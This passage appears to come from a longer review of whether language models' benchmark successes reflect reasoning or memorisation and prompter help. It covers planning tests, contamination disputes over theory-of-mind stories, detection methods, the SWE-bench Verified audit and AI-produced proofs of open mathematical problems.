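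Later models did even better on the disguised problems. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, found that Gemini-3-flash solved 97% without tools, although GPT-5.4 solved only 33%. They had another language model compare each plan with a reference plan. This is less reliable than checking with VAL because a valid plan can differ from the reference.

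Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran the most demanding test, reported in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which now includes results for models from 2026. They compared language models with leading planning programs on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, some with hundreds of blocks. The models could not use tools, and the validator VAL checked the plans but sent no feedback.

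| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best planning program | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

The human help in the prompts consisted of two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. A model could not get the solution to a particular problem from this help, and GPT-4.1 made little use of it. Recognition of familiar puzzles cannot explain the whole result either. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written steps show that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems with random names than with ordinary ones.

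So a human prompter cannot explain these scores. Kambhampati's warning still applies when someone guides a model through a problem and then reports that the model solved it.

### Does training against verifiers change the verdict?

Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models are better, and explains this in a way that fits his earlier argument. During training, a model such as R1 produces many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check. The training procedure then makes the successful attempts more likely. Kambhampati and his co-authors call this "train time LLM-Modulo", because the checker that was once used alongside the model is now used to train it. They describe the result as a better generator of guesses, and suggest that training gradually turns reasoning into retrieval.

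His group had been somewhat more generous in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). The paper described o1 as fundamentally different from earlier models, a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning. OpenAI had disclosed little about o1 at the time, and the group guessed that it had an extra mechanism for selecting chains of thought. R1 later showed that an ordinary language model could do similar things after further training.

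In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati places reasoning models between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. He does not dispute their results, and said "We are in wondrous times" of an OpenAI model's solution to a well-known open problem in mathematics. But he disputes that the text a model writes before its answer records how it reached that answer. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which models improved after training on incorrect or meaningless steps paired with correct answers. In his lab's *Beyond Semantics*, further training made the solutions more accurate without making the written steps more valid.

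These findings are a good reason not to treat the written steps as an explanation. They are weaker evidence that no reasoning takes place, because a model could compute an answer in a way that its text does not reflect. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a human would. He also thinks discussing what models can do is more productive than discounting it because of how they do it.

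Training a model against a verifier answers the original charge, because a Clever Hans effect requires help during the test and the verifier is no longer present then. If years of correction had taught Hans to add without seeing his questioner, Pfungst would have had no cueing to expose. Kambhampati's remaining claim is that the models retrieve more than they reason. Testing this requires knowing how closely the problems resemble their training data.

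## The view that models have already seen the answers

Outsiders can rarely tell how closely a test resembles a model's training data, because the data are vast and the developers of most leading models keep them secret. They can therefore easily suspect contamination but struggle to rule it out.

Tests get into training data in several ways. Programs that collect web pages for training copy past exam papers from public websites. The psychologist Taylor Webb said in MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* that many published tests were almost certainly in the training data of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so "we really can't conclude much of anything" from good scores. The copy need not be exact. A forum post may explain the answer in other words, and a textbook may describe the test and the mistakes people usually make. A developer may also train a model on failures that researchers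 have published.

Developers can search their training data for test items. OpenAI did this for the exams it gave GPT-4, and it used paywalled questions for a medical exam. But a search for matching text will miss paraphrases, and nobody outside the company can repeat the search.

Exposure to test data does not guarantee a good score, however. Shapira and colleagues note that OpenAI admitted training GPT-4 on test data from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks. One of their six tests, on who knows or thinks what, came from that collection. GPT-4 scored 43% on it, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%. This task may not have been in the leaked data, but if it was, GPT-4 still performed poorly on it.

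### The dispute over Kosinski's stories

Within weeks of Kosinski's preprint, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, AI researchers at New York University, replied in a post called *How Not to Test GPT-3*. Psychologists have written about false-belief tasks for decades, and they argued that GPT-3 "has almost certainly read about this experiment again and again and again". Bjarnason (2023), a web developer, quoted the line in his notes and extended the explanation to every amazing result of this kind.

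Marcus and Davis also gave examples of failures, but these were less convincing. In one story, somebody moves a bookmark while its owner is out of the room. A reader pointed out that the owner might see the bookmark's new position when she came back, and reported that ChatGPT answered correctly once the story ruled this out.

*Are A.I. Text Generators Thinking Like Humans* (Gilson, 2023) reports Kosinski's reply that he had designed his tests to be unfamiliar to the models. A research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, and the models he tested were trained on data collected before September 2021, so verbatim copies are unlikely. But Kosinski had already tried 20 of the stories on earlier GPT models, which did badly. When he returned to the stories in January 2023, a newer model solved nearly all of them. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers, so it could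 in principle have kept the stories and trained on them, though there is no evidence that it did.

Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a developer updates a model on the items it failed and its scores rise, even though it still works the same way. In their example, a machine with a memorised multiplication table, like Ullman's, adds an entry after every mistake, so it fails less and less often without ever learning to multiply.

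*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) describes an early suspicion of this sort. The economist Gary Smith had published some of GPT-3's silly answers, including one to a question about walking downstairs. When he asked the question again some months later, GPT-3 gave the same sensible answer every time. OpenAI may have corrected that answer, or it may have improved the model generally. The repetition proves little, because a model repeats its answers when its settings allow little randomness.

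Hu and colleagues recommend testing openly available models, because researchers can keep a fixed copy. They add that writing new items does not solve the problem for closed models. This is true of items that researchers reuse, since each use may pass them to the developer, but a new item is still safe the first time they use it.

Shapira and colleagues go further than Marcus and Davis, arguing that without access to the training data, nobody can test the claim that theory of mind emerged spontaneously in GPT models. Supporting that claim would require ruling out training on related tests, online descriptions of those tests, and conversations with users. Researchers could still test a similar claim about a model whose training data is published.

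Shapira and colleagues also looked for contamination in SocialIQa, a benchmark of questions about everyday social situations. Its creators keep a second test set secret. Shapira and colleagues drew 11 samples of 100 questions from each set and compared the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Neither model did significantly better on the public set. They call this result inconclusive, and it does not rule out training on similar questions. But with samples of this size, a gap of six points or more would usually have been significant, so memorised answers probably added little to these scores.

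### When does exposure count as learning?

Kosinski accepts that the models had seen stories like his. He regards this as central to his argument, because he never claimed that theory of mind would appear at random. He thinks a model would learn it from such stories.

Both sides agree that there was exposure but disagree about what the model gained from it. A useful test is whether the benefit carries over to questions that the material it saw does not answer. We say that a student who practises on last year's exam and then does well on this year's has learned something. If the student does well only when last year's questions come up again, the practice was closer to leakage.

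New test items can differ from old ones a little or a lot, and how different they must be depends on the claim. New stories in the old format are enough to show that a model can handle that format. Kosinski claimed a general ability, so the transparent containers were a reasonable test even though the standard stories had not prepared the model for them. GPT-4's failures on the transparent-container stories suggest that in 2023 much of what it had learned still depended on the familiar plots.

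### Ways of detecting contamination

One way to test whether models have already seen the answers is to write a new version of an old test. The writers follow the original specification, keep the new items private, and give both versions to the same models. If a model does better on the old version, memory is a likely reason. The comparison fails if the new items are harder, so the writers must first check that people find both versions equally difficult. A secret half of an existing test, as in SocialIQa, avoids this problem if the creators divided the items at random.

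Researchers can instead compare a model's scores on problems that appeared before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, and look for a sudden drop at that point. A gradual drop may only mean that problems are getting harder. This method relies on the developer's stated cutoff, which may not cover later rounds of training.

The third approach is to alter the items themselves. Suppose a well-known puzzle has the answer 12. The researcher changes one number so that the answer becomes 15, then checks the model's answer. A wrong answer of 12 is much more informative than one of 14, because 12 is the answer to the original puzzle. Changing the wording but not the answer is a weaker test, since a model may still recognise the reworded item. Alterations can also add auxiliary demands, as with Ullman's stories.

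The most direct check is to give the model part of a test item and ask it to complete the rest. If it does so word for word, and the text is too unusual to guess, the model has almost certainly seen the item. Researchers can estimate how easy such text is to guess by running the same check on items written after the model's training cutoff. A model that cannot complete the text may still have seen a paraphrase.

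Completion shows that a model has seen an item but not how much this helped. Suppose that a model would solve a share a of the items without having seen them, and has memorised a share m, which are no easier or harder than the rest. Its score is then

S = m + (1 − m)a

and memory has added m(1 − a). If the model has memorised 40% of the items and would have solved 80% anyway, it scores 88%, a gain of eight points. A weaker model that would have solved only 20% scores 52%, a gain of 32 points. The same contamination therefore flatters weak models far more than strong ones, and a long list of memorised items is compatible with a small effect on the score.

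### The case of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting its results on a benchmark it had helped create. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a report of a real problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to pass tests it cannot see. The original fixes are public, and many developers train models on the projects they come from.

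OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for 15 turns, adapting its approach along the way. GPT-5 had the original fix and could have given it away, much as von Osten gave away the answers to Hans, so for the strongest cases OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 produced an exact fix from a short hint.

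OpenAI does not estimate how many points this added to any model's score, but its audit of difficult tasks gives a rough idea. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Many of the flawed tasks had hidden tests that required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name. About 82 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, compared with the best reported score of 80.9%.

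GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If it solved all of them from memory, memorization added 6.2 points to its score. The true figure could be lower, because a model may guess a conventional name rather than remember it, or higher, because memory may also have helped with ordinary tasks. A model that scores about 80% would still have solved most of the benchmark without those 31 tasks.

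One of the 31 shows how hard it can be to tell learning apart from leakage. The hidden tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task did not mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, had introduced this setting around version 4.1. Knowing this is part of a Django programmer's job, but it gives away part of the answer in a test of whether the model can work out a repair from the problem report.

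The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since contaminated tests can make rival models, especially open-source ones, look better. This is a reason for others to check OpenAI's evidence, but that evidence also counts against OpenAI's own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The public part of this benchmark is harder and has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Using its own method, OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Memorizing the fixes is a poor explanation for most of that rise.

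The same audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, so OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best model scored 80.3%, which means it passed some of the broken tasks too. Some of these had tests loose enough to accept incomplete repairs, which raises scores without any contamination.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The strongest evidence that models don't just rely on memorised answers comes from problems that had no known answer. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has built a benchmark of such problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. The newsletter *AI #153* noted that every model and every person scored zero when the benchmark appeared.

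Since then, AI has solved several famous open problems. One concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up the same products, except that the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there are none for the permanent that use only addition and multiplication. Complexity theorists write this conjecture as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as a step towards the more famous P ≠ NP.

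On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof, and OpenAI released another later that day. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, compares the two results. Anthropic's proof shows that for a grid with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c(log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c. The exponent on the right keeps rising as n grows, so the number of operations eventually exceeds n², n¹⁰⁰ and every other fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but still enough.

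*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research model of Claude found the result and wrote the 70-page paper, and that Anthropic's researchers helped with the presentation. Claude also wrote the proof in about 73,000 lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The model had no stored proof to recall, and the people prompting it had none to leak. Specialists had worked on the problem for 47 years, so it is hard to believe that an old paper contained an answer nobody had noticed, as may happen with obscure questions. Lean also could not have produced the result just by signalling when to stop, as an answer key does in repeated prompting, because the chance of blindly guessing a 70-page proof is effectively zero, however many attempts one allows.

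The model could have picked up the expected conclusion from its training data, though, since most experts believed the conjecture was true. This objection does not apply to the result OpenAI released the next day, a proof that ω is exactly 9/4. The exponent ω describes how the work of multiplying two large square matrices grows with their size. The method taught in school gives an exponent of 3, and Volker Strassen found a method with a lower one in the late 1960s. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson recalls that colleagues had often been extremely confident that ω was 2, so a model that repeated expert opinion would have given the wrong number.

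Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists ten more open problems that an internal OpenAI model solved, on subjects as different as quantum games and infinite groups.

People still chose the problems and could have suggested a line of attack, a kind of help that Pfungst's questioners never gave Hans. In September 2025 Aaronson described a much more collaborative case (quoted in Willison, 2025). GPT-5 gave him a wrong argument about quantum complexity, he explained how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it came up with something better. He thought such help was useful to people who otherwise knew what they were doing. This fits Kambhampati's description quite well, although Aaronson had no solution to leak and the model supplied an idea he needed. In the VP ≠ VNP case, Anthropic credits the model with the discovery itself.

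The training data also contained decades of papers on related problems, including the techniques that specialists had tried. Mathematicians learn their methods from earlier papers too, and we do not usually say that they have seen the answer. One could call these new proofs retrieval because they combine known methods, but a good deal of what people call reasoning would then count as retrieval too.
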